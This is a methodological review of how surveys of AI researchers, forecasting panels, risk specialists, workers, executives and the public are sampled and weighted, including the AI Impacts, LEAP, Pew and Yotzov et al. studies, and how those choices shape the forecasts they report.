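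A smaller survey would also have to ask fewer questions. AI Impacts sends some questions to as few as 5% of its respondents, which was about 139 people in 2023. With 1,380 respondents, 5% would be 69 people, too few to compare men with women or Asia with North America.

As a compromise, Grace suggests paying some randomly chosen people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. If the response rate among them doubled and the median risk stayed at 5%, the critics would have a much weaker case. If the median fell to 2%, AI Impacts would know roughly how large the bias was. The experiment would not require changing the whole survey, and it would test people's opinions directly, which comparisons of gender and education cannot do.

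### The rise from 5% to 10%

The median risk doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this overstates how much opinion changed, partly because respondents tend to give round numbers. When many say 5% and many others say 10%, the median jumps from one to the other as soon as the share giving at least 10% passes one half. That share was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording of the question, and Portfolio reports that it was 51% in 2024 across the three versions combined.

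It is arithmetically possible that nobody changed their mind between the two surveys. On the 2023 wording where 38 out of 100 respondents gave at least 10%, removing 24 of the other 62 would leave 38 out of 76, exactly half. The response rate fell by about a third between the surveys, so enough people dropped out. But they would have had to come overwhelmingly from the less worried researchers, and no evidence suggests that they did.

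A real change of opinion seems more likely, since the forecasts for HLMI have also moved earlier in each round. The biggest shift, from 2059 to 2047, came between 2022 and 2023, when the response rate hardly changed. But AI Impacts also expanded its list from two venues to six in 2023. Comparing only the NeurIPS and ICML authors in both years would show how much of the 12-year shift was due to the new venues. Surveying the same people each time would be better still, as Engelberg and colleagues recommended for economic forecasters.

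### Who is not on the list

Grace's replies all concern people who were invited. They can show that the respondents are reasonably similar to the authors on the list, but not that those authors are similar to everyone else who knows about AI. Payments, reminders and carefully worded emails can't fix this, because people who aren't on the list never receive them.

The current list consists of researchers who published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences; at AAAI or IJCAI, which cover a wider range of AI topics; or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. AI Impacts writes to every author whose contact details it can find. The rule is transparent and in one respect inclusive, because a student who helped with a single paper gets the same invitation as a professor with 40. An engineer who built the software for an experiment also qualifies if the paper lists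 them as an author.

Surveys of published AI researchers exclude engineers who do not publish. These engineers may know better than most published researchers how often systems fail outside the laboratory. They may also know less about new methods, so it is hard to say whether they would expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier or later than the researchers surveyed.

The survey increasingly misses researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts itself thinks they are probably under-represented, because their employers have been publishing less at the venues on the list. Researchers are less likely to publish a result the more commercially important it is, so the survey misses people just when they have learned something that others don't know.

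Company researchers who don't publish have seen unreleased systems, which may lead some of them to expect faster progress. They may also own shares in their company or have joined it because they already believed in rapid progress. Suppose they make up 20% of all AI researchers and would give HLMI a 70% chance by 2042, while published researchers give it 50%. The figure for the whole profession would then be 54%, a modest difference, but these numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones to replace them. If the company researchers do have better information, a policymaker might learn more from their 70% than from the average.

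*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People rarely spend a decade working on a technology they expect to fail. A list of last year's authors leaves out researchers who lost faith in machine learning and moved to another subject. It also leaves out neuroscientists and economists who doubt that current methods will lead to human-level AI, unless they publish at an AI conference.

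Deployers and users are also absent unless they publish. How much this matters depends on what the survey is used for. The HLMI question is about what machines will be able to do, not when organisations will adopt them. A hospital manager who has spent two years getting an AI system approved has no special insight into when machines will be able to read every scan, but does know why a hospital might take years to start using such a machine. Readers who treat 2042 as the year when jobs disappear are relying on this knowledge of adoption, which the survey did not collect. Cost is a partial exception, because HLMI must be cheaper than human workers, and deployers know what it costs to install a system and check its work.

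AI Impacts reports its results as the views of researchers who have published at certain venues, and Portfolio states that the sample does not represent all AI experts or the AI industry. The results become misleading when someone shortens this description to "experts say".

### Do different lists give different answers?

Some evidence suggests that the choice of venue affects forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Their median respondent saw a 50% chance that within 25 years AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people were then paid to do. The conference someone attended made a statistically significant difference to every forecast, and attendees of a meeting devoted to human-level AI gave the earliest dates. Attendees of the AGI conferences also gave the earliest date in Müller and Bostrom's survey. People who travel to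 a meeting about human-level AI presumably think it is already worth discussing. Together, the two results show that an organiser can move the forecast date by years through the choice of conference alone.

Surveying a broader group made less difference to answers about risk. When AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six in 2023, the answers about extinction stayed similar. This is a useful but limited check, because researchers who publish at the four new venues are close colleagues of those at the first two, and many publish at several. Adding engineers or hospital managers would be a much more demanding test.

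In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, only 3% of more than 4,000 researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most. This might appear to contradict AI Impacts. Grace considers the survey weaker than her own, partly because of its 4% response rate and partly because the organisers did not select the population transparently and apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. If these criticisms are right, they are good reasons to be careful with the 3%.

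But the two results are compatible even if both surveys are accurate. Someone can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something that is already happening. The 2024 AI Impacts respondents seem to have felt this way. When they rated a list of possible problems, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figure for very powerful AI with badly chosen goals was 46%. If they had instead been asked an open question and allowed one answer each, few would probably have mentioned extinction. Much of the apparent conflict between the two groups of researchers therefore comes from asking one group how likely a catastrophe is and the other which problem matters most.

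The effects of sample, wording and date are hard to separate, as a small recent poll shows. In early October 2026, the website Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, which appear online before peer review. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Counting preprints brings in people who have never had a paper accepted at a conference on AI Impacts' list, including some who work at companies.

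The poll does not show that this wider group expects human-level AI much sooner than AI Impacts' respondents do. It defined AGI as a system that performs a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is far less demanding than HLMI. Its respondents had also seen almost two more years of progress. With 103 answers, the margin of error on the 22.3% would be about eight points even if the sample were random. To measure the effect of the list, someone would have to ask both groups the same question in the same month.

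## Who sits on panels of AI forecasters and AI risk specialists?

A survey of published AI authors misses most economists, policy staff and company engineers. An organiser can instead decide in advance which kinds of expert to include and recruit people of each kind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, did this for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP has answered forecasting questions about AI roughly every month since June 2025. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sought a similar mix for a Delphi survey on the risks of AI, meant mainly to set priorities.

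### How LEAP chose its experts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

The institute drew up a separate list for each kind of expert. The computer scientists were highly cited authors from several age groups and researchers with top-rated papers at leading conferences. The economists had written highly cited papers on AI and technology, belonged to a standing panel of leading American economists, or had attended economics conferences on AI. For industry, the institute looked for people who had contributed to the most advanced models or worked at AI companies that had raised a lot of money. The policy specialists were research staff at institutions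 prominent in debates about AI.

The institute also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others, which added 172 invitations. A recommended person had to meet one of the other criteria or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for doctoral students and other junior researchers). These rules excluded only seven of the recommended people who enrolled.

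| Group | Names on the lists | Took part | Share | Final panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

The final panel has more people than joined from the lists, probably because it includes others who joined on a recommendation. The institute also regrouped people by their current employer, so a computer scientist who now works at an AI company counts as industry.

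People on the industry list were less than a third as likely to take part as people on the policy list. The institute added more names and so got enough industry staff to compare with the other groups, but those who joined may still differ from the many who did not.

Superforecasters were much easier to recruit, and 60 of the 67 the institute invited took part. The public sample came mostly from people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies. The institute recruited additional older Republicans and people whose education ended at high school, then weighted the public sample's answers to match the American population on traits such as age, income and party.

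### Who agreed to take part

Murphy and colleagues compared the experts who took part with those they had invited. The two groups had similar experience, and the top-cited computer scientists who took part had nearly as many citations as those invited. However, only 8% of participants worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited.

The other large difference was in ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with limited resources and have long taken an interest in the dangers of AI. About 28% of participants had such ties, compared with 14% of invitees. If the two figures are comparable, invitees with ties were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as other invitees. The definition of ties was deliberately broad and included people whose employer had once received money from the movement.

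This gives some support to critics of the AI Impacts surveys, who suspected that people worried about AI are more willing to answer questions about it. But when Murphy and colleagues reduced the weight of these participants to match their share of the invitees, the results barely changed. That is reassuring for LEAP's early questions, which were mostly about what AI systems will be able to do and how widely people will use them, but less so for questions about human extinction, on which people with ties to effective altruism are more likely to hold unusual views.

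The institute used a standard weighting method called raking, which adjusts the weights for one trait after another until the sample roughly matches the target on all of them. This raised the share of staff from leading labs from 8% to 16%, so each of them counted about twice, on the assumption that colleagues who did not take part would have answered similarly. That assumption may be wrong if the lab employees with the most sensitive knowledge were the least willing to share their forecasts.

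LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey, over three times what AI Impacts offers, and they can win prizes for accuracy. But 23% fewer experts completed the second wave than the first. The drop between the second and third waves was only 4%, so most of those who stayed after the first wave seem to have kept taking part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP first repeated a question in its eighth wave. Because the institute tracks individuals, it can distinguish changes in who responds from changes of mind.

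### Do the four kinds of expert disagree?

Murphy and colleagues found little sign that economists were more sceptical about AI and industry staff more enthusiastic. They took 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress, and compared all six pairs of the four expert groups on each one. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

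At the 5% threshold, about 20 comparisons would have been significant even if the groups had been identical. The extra 12 are weak evidence of real differences because the comparisons overlap. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, and the same people often gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for several dates. If the economists on the panel happened to be cautious about one question, that could produce several significant results.

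Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the experts into groups makes differences harder to detect. For example, they asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert said 18%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 9% to 30%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Suppose industry staff in general would say 20% on average and economists 15%. With 76 people in one group and 68 in the other, a standard test would miss this difference about half the time. The gap would have to be about seven points for the test to detect it four times out of five.

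A single comparison that finds no significant difference is therefore poor evidence that two groups agree, but all 408 comparisons together are much better evidence. If gaps equivalent to those five points were typical, about half of the comparisons should have been significant, or well over 100 even after allowing for people who dropped out. Only 32 were, which is closer to what we would expect if the typical gap were a point or two on the work-hours question. Moderate differences between the four groups cannot be common, although a few could have gone undetected.

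Larger differences could also exist within a group. Only 20 of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If these 20 gave forecasts eight points higher than everyone else on the work-hours question, the average for all industry members would rise by only about two points, which would probably be too little to detect in the comparison with economists. The result casts doubt on the idea that people in the AI industry as a whole expect faster progress, but it is much weaker evidence about staff at the companies building the most powerful systems.

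Murphy and colleagues collected statements from 2024 and 2025 in which the leaders of those companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most LEAP experts expected slower progress. Chief executives have products to sell and investors to reassure, so their public statements may not match what they or their staff would say in an anonymous survey.

The experts disagree mostly within professions rather than between them. A quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. A panel with equal numbers of economists and computer scientists may therefore still not balance optimists and pessimists. The institute has not yet established what explains the disagreement.

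### What the four groups have in common

Agreement among these four groups does not show that other people would agree with them. Murphy and colleagues say they wanted prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. This is sensible if the aim is to learn what such experts think. But policymakers seldom consult people such as call centre managers about the future of AI, so a panel chosen this way will leave them out too.

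The industry group consists mainly of people who build AI or work for companies that do. Citation counts were available for 59% of the group, with a median of 9,100, higher than for the computer scientists or the economists. Many of these people are evidently researchers who work at companies. Selecting companies by the computing power behind their models or the money they have raised also favours large firms, and would leave out a hospital that uses someone else's system.

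The organisers also gave all four groups the same background figures for each question, which helps busy people answer but can lead them all into the same mistake. For the question on work hours, they told respondents that generative AI already assisted 2% of hours. A later version of the study behind this figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the low starting figure pulled everyone's forecasts down, comparing economists with computer scientists would not reveal it. Someone who had watched an office start using AI might have found 2% suspiciously low, although one office is weak evidence about a whole country.

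People who deploy AI would probably have most to add on questions about adoption. LEAP asked, for example, what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2030. The answer depends on permits, insurance and repair depots as well as on how well the cars drive. The experts did consider such obstacles. One wrote that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it" when explaining why change would be slow.

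Superforecasters are a useful comparison because the institute chose them for past accuracy rather than prominence. In 69% of cases, their forecasts did not differ significantly from the experts'. In the rest, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. Their median for driverless rides in 2030 was 8%, while the experts' was 20%. But they expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while the experts expected 25%. How panelists are chosen can therefore change a forecast a great deal on some questions, and not always in the same direction.

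### Experts and the public

The gap between experts and the public was wider. Members of the public expected significantly less progress than experts on 71% of the same 68 forecasts and significantly more on 21%.

| Forecast for 2030 | Median expert | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 18% | 10% |
| Ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 20% | 12% |
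| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 75% | 50% |

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 7.8% for expert groups, because larger samples reveal smaller differences. With 1,400 people on one side and 339 on the other, a test can detect gaps less than half as large as those it could find between economists and industry staff. Murphy and colleagues also report a measure that does not grow with sample size. If an expert and a member of the public are picked at random, the expert predicts faster progress in roughly 58% of cases and the member of the public in 42%, leaving ties aside. The two groups do differ, but their predictions overlap heavily.

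To check whether members of the public had answered carelessly or misunderstood the questions, Murphy and colleagues compared people who had forecast accurately in other studies with people who had not. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation. The median member of the public also spent 29 minutes on each survey, less than the experts' 44 but far more than most opinion polls take.

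However, these 1,400 people can't represent AI users or deployers. Some of them no doubt use AI at work, but the institute recruited and weighted them to represent Americans, not people with experience of AI. A forecast from someone who has never used a chatbot counts as much as one from someone who uses one all day. To learn how experience affects forecasts, the institute would have to report the two groups' answers separately.

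On one question, the public appeared to expect faster progress than experts did. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert's figure for this scenario was 23% and the public's was 26%. The institute at first reported these figures as the probability each group gave to rapid progress.

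Respondents had to estimate what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Someone who is sure that progress will be middling, but that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, would answer 23% for the rapid scenario. So might someone with very different beliefs, who sees a 23% chance of an undeniable revolution and a 77% chance of hardly any change. After critics pointed this out, the organisers corrected the wording in the white paper and in their online announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The three-point gap is therefore weak evidence about who expects faster progress, especially since the public had to guess what other people would say.

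### Who ranked the risks of AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT-led Delphi survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, from biased decisions to AI-assisted weapons, panellists estimated how much harm it could do over five years and judged who was most vulnerable to it and who was responsible for dealing with it.

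The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as before. A "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, which would be far less severe. The figures are averages of personal judgments, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as measured frequencies.

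To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as a post at an AI lab, think tank or government AI agency, or at least three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The team emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a form for people to nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks.

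The number of people invited is known only for the direct emails and nominations. Of the 826 people contacted in these ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panellists (40% of the panel) presumably came through the public form and the networks. Nobody knows how many people saw those invitations, so the response rate for the whole panel can't be calculated.

Saeri and colleagues say that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned about it than other experts. They add that their panellists are risk specialists, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that in earlier research, experts often gave higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. For both reasons, the 10% figures may be too high. The team could have checked the effect of volunteering by comparing people who put themselves forward with those who answered an email,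 since the second group at least did not seek out the survey.

Panellists also selected themselves within the survey, rating the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it. Each risk therefore had a different set of judges. Lack of transparency in AI systems had 163, while environmental harm had only 34. Someone who has made a career of studying the environmental harm AI causes probably thinks it is serious. The ranking would still be right if specialists in every field exaggerated equally, but they may not have. The five risks rated most severe averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so a few different judges could have reordered them.

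### The people the panel judged

Panellists rated users of AI and people affected by its decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Most panellists belonged to none of these groups. Among the 227 who named their type of employer, 69% worked for universities or other research organisations, 5% for governments and 4% for companies developing the most advanced AI. Of the 211 who gave their region, 79% came from Europe or North America.

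Researchers have some advantage in judging who is responsible because they stand outside the dispute, whereas developers and governments might each blame the other. Researchers also have less to lose from an honest answer than a company that might be sued. However, they may underestimate how hard it is for a regulator with six staff to inspect a model, or for a clerk to question a computer's decision.

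Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about vulnerability as mostly factual, because better evidence could show who is exposed to which risk. They regard disagreement about responsibility as mostly about values, such as how far a company should be responsible for what others do with its product. Users and affected people could supply some of the missing facts about vulnerability, but their claim to a say on responsibility, as on research priorities, does not depend on such knowledge.

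Some deployers did take part. The paper's co-authors, many of whom sat on the panel, include staff of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the General Bank of Canada, the African telecoms company MTN and the job-advertising company SEEK, all of which are likely to use AI in their own services. The Commonwealth Bank also paid for the study and reviewed its design, although Saeri and colleagues say that it had no influence on the data or their interpretation. Since the team recruited these people as risk specialists and did not report deployers' answers separately, readers cannot tell whether deployers saw the risks differently.

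The panellists all used AI, as most professionals now do, but as a group they lacked the experience of someone with little choice about it, such as a driver whose shifts an algorithm sets. One panellist made a related point about lending, arguing that a biased system creates some risk for a bank that uses it but much greater risk for the person who doesn't get the loan.

### Overreliance on AI

Users' answers might have mattered most for the risk that Saeri and colleagues call overreliance and unsafe use. It includes trusting an AI system in a medical emergency when it is wrong, becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and losing touch with other people as a result. Overreliance ranked eighth of 24 risks when all the panellists picked the three that concerned them most, but twentieth on severity, which was rated by the panellists who claimed expertise in it.

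Saeri and colleagues suggest two reasons for such gaps. People may pick risks outside their own field because they hear a lot about them, or they may care about harms that the severity scale does not capture well. The scale supports the second explanation. It covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to infrastructure and breaches of privacy, but has no category for loneliness, emotional dependence or the loss of a skill. A specialist who expected millions of people to become dependent on chatbots would have had no obvious place to record it. Different people also answered the two questions, so the gap could come from who answered, the scale or both.

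Users could tell the panel whether they check a chatbot's medical advice before acting on it, and whether they see less of their friends than they used to. But people may not notice their own overreliance. Someone who trusts a chatbot completely has little reason to report a problem, and a relative or a doctor might give a more accurate account. Adding users to the panel could therefore have moved overreliance up or down the list.

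Even overreliance's eighth place is uncertain. Only 26.8% of panellists chose the most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.6% chose the fifth most common. With 272 panellists, the margin of error on each figure is about five points, before accounting for any bias in recruitment. A modest number of users who cared strongly about overreliance could have moved it up several places.

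## Do deployers, workers and the public give different answers about AI?

Ordinary adults, workers, company executives and staff at an AI company often answer survey questions about AI differently from AI specialists. But most surveys of these groups asked about jobs, productivity or hopes and fears, so they can't show whether deployers would expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier or later than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys do.

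### The public and AI experts

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 US adults in August and 1,013 US-based AI experts between August and October. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports large gaps between the two groups on some questions and almost none on others.

| Share who say that | AI experts | US adults |
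|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| They want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| They are highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |

Some of these questions combine a forecast with a value judgement. Two people could agree that AI will replace most call centre staff and still disagree about whether its effect on the country will be positive. The questions about jobs are closer to pure forecasts, and on those the experts were more optimistic than the public in some answers and more pessimistic in others. A smaller share of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs overall, but almost twice the share expected fewer jobs for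 truck drivers. About three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers.

Adults who said they were unsure, between 13% and 26% depending on the occupation, account for part of the gap. If 26% were unsure about truck drivers and all of them leaned towards the experts' view, the public's figure would rise from 33% to 59%, close to the experts' 62%. They are unlikely to have all leaned that way, so some of the disagreement is probably real. The experts may know more about self-driving trucks, and the public may know more about what drivers do besides driving. Nobody can check either group's answer until the 2040s.

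No ready-made list of American AI experts exists, so Pew Research Center collected the names of everyone who spoke at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 or published in their proceedings. It found 8,377 people who seemed to live in the US and emailed 7,933 of them. Some of the conferences were academic, such as NeurIPS, while others covered ethics, government or business, such as the AI in Finance Summit. The list probably reached some deployers whom AI Impacts misses, such as a bank's head of AI who gives talks but publishes nothing. However, McClain and colleagues did not report deployers' answers separately, and their category of private companies groups the bank with the firm that sold it an AI system.

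About 13% of the experts replied. The public's response rate was only 3%, because Pew also counts as non-respondents the people who declined to join its standing panel or later left it. The public's answers are still easier to generalise from, because Pew could weight them to match official statistics on the adult population. No such statistics exist for AI experts, so Pew left their answers unweighted and states that they represent only the experts who replied.

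Weighting could have changed the experts' results, because male and female experts answered differently: 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that roughly a quarter of the expert respondents were women. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been just under 50%, still almost three times the public's 17%. The gap between experts and the public was wider among men (41 points) than among women (24 points).

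Pew had too few replies from Black and Hispanic experts, and from experts in government and nonprofits, to report their views separately. Very few experts replied to its first invitations. The researchers then rewrote the invitation to emphasise the topic and, after a small experiment, offered $25 for a completed survey. Emphasising the topic may have attracted people with strong feelings about AI, but it is hard to say whether most would have been enthusiasts or critics.

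### 47% or 9% of jobs?

An older dispute about automation is often described as a disagreement between experts and workers. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. They started by labeling 70 occupations with help from machine-learning researchers at a workshop. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

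Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict the 70 labels from official descriptions of how much each occupation depends on skills that computers lacked, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They used the model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, and counted those above 70% as high risk.

Three years later, in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They used an international survey in which workers reported how often they did tasks such as advising people or working with colleagues, but not whether a machine could replace them. Arntz and colleagues took Frey and Osborne's probabilities, estimated how they varied with the tasks and characteristics that workers reported, and calculated a new probability for each worker.

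Both figures therefore rest on the same experts' judgments about machines. They differ mainly because Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation alike, while Arntz and colleagues allowed for people with the same job title doing different work. For example, if an occupation has 100 clerks and an 80% probability of automation, all 100 count as high risk because they are above the 70% threshold. But if half of them spend much of the day with clients, their probability might be 65%, and that of the other half 95%. The average is still 80%, but only 50 clerks are above the threshold.

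Workers' reports corrected a mistake here, since few bookkeepers only keep books. But the method may also have made the figure too low. A statistical model that predicts individual risk poorly produces estimates closer to the middle, so fewer jobs pass 70% even if the work in each occupation is identical. Employment figures can't settle the dispute, because both teams estimated what machines could do, and a company may keep its clerks for years after a machine could replace them.

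### What workers want AI to do

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study led by Yijia Shao of Stanford University, asked 1,500 American workers which of their tasks they would like an AI agent to take over. An AI agent is a system that can carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The answers covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations, and AI experts rated how well current technology could do the same tasks. Workers favoured automating about 46% of the tasks.

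The researchers combined the two sets of ratings into a map for choosing research and investment priorities. Tasks that workers want automated are ready for products if AI can already do them, and are good research topics if it cannot yet. Automating tasks that AI can do but workers want to keep is likely to meet resistance. An organiser who asked only the AI experts would not know which of the tasks AI can do are ones that workers want to keep.

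A mismatch on this map, like the gaps between patients' and researchers' priorities, may not reflect a disagreement about the facts. The researchers didn't ask both workers and experts what AI can do, so the map can't show whether the two groups judge its abilities differently. They came closer to a direct comparison with a five-level scale of how much human involvement a task should have. Workers generally preferred more involvement than the experts thought necessary, but the workers were still describing what they wanted, while the experts were describing what the technology required.

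The results for single occupations are rough, because the researchers included any occupation with responses from at least ten workers. If five out of ten people want a task automated, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points either way, even for a random sample. The experts gave their ratings in mid-2025 or earlier, and those ratings go out of date whenever a better model appears. Workers' preferences may last longer, although people may change their minds after seeing an agent do a task well or badly.

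### What executives expect

The best recent evidence from deployers is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It used panels run by three central banks and an Australian university. In the American and British panels, staff recruit executives by telephone and verify their identities. Respondents are not paid. Yotzov and colleagues consider this an advantage because impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of specialised groups. The German panel draws companies from the official business register and is open to firms with a single employee.

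About 69% of the companies used some kind of AI, but around nine in ten executives said it had had no effect on employment or productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

These averages depend on how Yotzov and colleagues converted the answers into numbers. Executives chose among five options, from a large fall (more than 5%) to a large rise. The researchers counted each large change as 7.5% and each small one as 2.5%, so an executive who planned to cut half the workforce counted the same as one who planned to cut 6%. If the large changes actually averaged 15%, the expected fall in employment would be about 1.2% and the expected rise in productivity about 2.3%.

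Yotzov and colleagues weighted each country by its number of responses, so Germany counted about two and a half times as much as the United States, although Germany has less than a third as many workers. German executives expected a productivity gain of 0.9%, while American executives expected 2.3%. Weighting the four countries by their number of workers instead would raise the overall expected gain from 1.4% to roughly 1.9%.

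The executives' answers about AI use show how much question wording and weighting can affect results. In the American panel, 78% of firms used AI, but the US Census Bureau's survey found only 18% of businesses using it in December 2025. Yotzov and colleagues weighted the American firms by employment, so one company with 5,000 staff counted as much as 1,000 companies with five. In early 2024, the same kind of weighting raised the Census Bureau's figure from 5% to 9%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the question, which let executives tick any technology on a list that included robotics and machine learning for data processing. The two figures therefore don't show that executives and the Census Bureau's respondents see different amounts of AI around them.

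AI specialists have not answered the executives' question. The closest forecast comes from LEAP, whose median expert said that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours in 2030. This is compatible with the American executives' expectations, because if AI saved people seven minutes in each assisted hour, output per worker would rise by about 2%. Economists have estimated productivity effects directly, but with models instead of surveys and over longer periods. Yotzov and colleagues cite one estimate of at most 0.66% over ten years and another of 1.5 percentage points a year. The American executives' figure is between the two, at about 0.75% a year, but the lower estimate measures productivity differently.

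### Executives and employees

Yotzov and colleagues also put their questions to about 3,000 American workers in December 2025. This is the most closely matched comparison of two groups in these studies, because the wording, date and time span were almost the same.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Executives, four countries | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of employees | −0.7% | −1.2% | +0.5% |
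| Sales per employee | +1.4% | +2.3% | +0.9% |

The fair comparison is between the two American groups, whose employment forecasts differed by 1.7 percentage points. For a company with 1,000 staff, this means the average executive expected AI to remove 12 jobs and the average employee expected it to add five. The two groups did not come from the same companies, but Yotzov and colleagues weighted the executives' responses by employment and the employees' responses to match the population, so differences in the kind of company are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

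Employees may not foresee the cuts. British executives who expected to reduce their workforce said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. A clerk would notice a colleague losing their job, but might not notice that the company had stopped advertising for new clerks. Both employees and executives may also believe what they would like to be true, and executives have reason to hope that expensive software will save money.

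The employees' optimism is compatible with Pew's finding that 64% of American adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, because the two surveys asked about different things. Pew asked about the whole country over 20 years, whereas Yotzov and colleagues asked about a person's own employer over three. Someone can think that AI will destroy many jobs, but not soon or not where they work. Pew also ran its survey 16 months earlier and included retired people and others without a job.

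Two groups surveyed sixteen months apart may give different answers only because expectations changed in the meantime. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed British executives twice, in early 2025 and around the end of the year, and the expected fall in employment grew from 0.8% to 1.4%. A survey of executives in February and one of employees in December could therefore have shown a gap of half a percentage point or more even if the two groups had agreed throughout the year.

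### What executives know and what they don't

Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives know how AI will affect their own part of the economy, although nobody, including technologists, knows enough to predict its effects on every part. They therefore add up thousands of forecasts about single companies. This works well for adoption and cost, because an executive knows whether the company has budgeted for an AI system, which a university researcher does not.

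The executives' record on ordinary business questions supports this up to a point. The researchers compared executives' forecasts of their own companies' sales and employment with what happened a year later, and the two were clearly related in both the American and British panels. In one panel, companies that expected to grow ten percentage points faster than others grew just under five points faster on average. The forecasts were evidently informative, but too extreme.

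Yotzov and colleagues also present charts in which their panels' sales and employment growth closely follow national statistics, and take this as evidence that the panels are representative. But they first adjusted the panels' figures to have the same average and spread as the official ones, so the charts can show that the panels' growth rises and falls with the economy, but not that panel members grow at the same rate as other companies.

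Executives probably know less than specialists about future AI capabilities. They use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% don't use it at all in a normal week. Few are likely to have seen an unreleased model. If they share a mistaken view of how fast AI will improve, averaging 6,000 of their forecasts will not remove the error.

Executives are also not the only people who can speak for a deployer. About 64% of respondents in the British panel were finance directors, who know what an AI system costs and how many people the company employs, but a clerk who corrects the system's invoices knows more about how often it fails. Yotzov and colleagues asked employees only about their use of AI, the number of staff and sales per worker.

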